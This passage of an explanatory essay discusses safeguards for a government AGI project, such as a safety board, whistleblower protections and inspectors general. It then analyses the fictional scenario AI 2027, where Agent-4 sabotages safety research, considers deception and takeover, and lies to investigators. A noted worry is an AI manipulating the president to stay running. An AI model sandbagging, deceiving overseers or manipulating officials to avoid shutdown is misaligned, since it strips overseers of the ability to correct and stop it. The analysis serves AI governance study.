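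These channels all lead to people inside the project or the executive branch. Congress would have to strengthen whistleblower law to ensure that staff can use them safely. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a broader rule that would cover anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The contractor law also exempts intelligence agencies, so it might not apply if one of them ran the project.

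The board would have the most power. Its members would be civilian experts on AI risk, and a supermajority of them would have to approve before the project could train a model at a new scale or use a finished one for its own research. At each stage, the technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue. The president could order a halt alone, but Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board the final decision on restarting. This asymmetry is sensible because an AI couldn't keep itself running by manipulating only the president.

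Congress would have to pass a law to make the board's decisions binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the models for the proposal, can inspect nuclear weapons sites, but the Energy Department may reject its recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, can make binding rules. But binding votes would be a weaker check if the president could replace the people who cast them. In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of that commission's five members, before his term ended. The Senate could refuse to confirm a compliant replacement. Congress could also write into the law that the board can't approve anything without enough members, so that dismissing them would stop the project.

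Hastings-Woodhouse's audit plan would face the same problem. She suggests a special inspector general with AI expertise, who could demand records and report to Congress, and a separate team to estimate the chance of catastrophe at every stage. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. Existing law also lets the defense secretary block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, although Congress must be notified. A special inspector general for AI would need a law without that exception, and congressional committees willing to act on the reports.

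Three of the safeguards are mostly about planning:

- **An intelligence division** would track China's progress and prepare for crises, including theft of the weights or an attempted coup by people in the project. It would be separate from the builders, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Congress's intelligence committees could compare its estimates with those of other agencies.
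- **A verification team** at a national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were obeying a treaty to limit AI, such as controls built into chips. Much of this work could take place outside the secret project, so Congress could fund it separately and allied scientists could judge it.
- **A plan for automated research** would set limits on what AI systems may do without people. If they made development 30 times faster, supervisors might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it. The board would approve the limits, but it could enforce them only if it had its own way of measuring the speed.

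Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. The rules would be most at risk during that pause, because a president who had promised to win a race would have a strong reason to get rid of them.

### Ten people and a suspect AI

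*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts a small group making this kind of decision. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads the world in AI and works closely with the government. By September 2027, copies of its model Agent-4 do most of its research. An older model then finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when engineers add random noise to it, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

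In October, someone leaks the team's memo to The New York Times. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The story then has two endings. In the one where people keep control, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. If two members had switched their votes, OpenBrain would have carried on. Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, and OpenBrain has used Agent-4's predecessor for advice on strategy and on dealing with the government, so the committee can't easily get information that hasn't passed through an AI.

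By the time of the vote, Kokotajlo and colleagues have removed or weakened most of the checks:

- OpenBrain has pushed out some staff who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers.
- Britain's testing institute was supposed to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain decided that using a model inside the company didn't count.
- Competing American companies are too far behind to check Agent-4 with a model of similar ability.
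- Congress learns of the danger from a newspaper, and courts and state governments play hardly any part.

Some of this is plausible. A company could exploit a vague definition of deployment without breaking any promise, and officials who punished Anthropic for its public criticism might also distrust engineers with similar views. And Congress took up the rogue agents of 2026 only after the public had heard about them.

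The lack of close competitors is less plausible. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Close competitors might find the same flaw in their own models and tell the world about it, though they would also make it harder for OpenBrain to pause.

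A government could remove those competitors. Later in the story, after the vote, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The order of events makes this merger look safer than it might be, because OpenBrain has already shut down Agent-4 with help from several dozen outside researchers, who questioned isolated copies of it and caught them telling contradictory lies. If the merger and its secrecy had come first, those researchers might already have been inside the project and shared its assumptions, or had no access to it.

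The story is fiction, and its authors chose its outcomes. They also warn that the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. Their later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies on a verified agreement between the United States and China and on spreading the technology's power widely, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes what appears to be the same plan, in which multiple companies in multiple countries would continue to develop AI slowly.

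Even so, the slowdown ending depends heavily on a single check, one person's leak of a memo. The committee slows down because of public pressure and its members' own fears, and the public knows about Agent-4 only because of that leak. The government had started wiretapping OpenBrain's employees two months earlier to protect its secrets. If the wiretaps had caught the leaker first, the White House would have had much less reason to set up the committee, and its members might never have voted.
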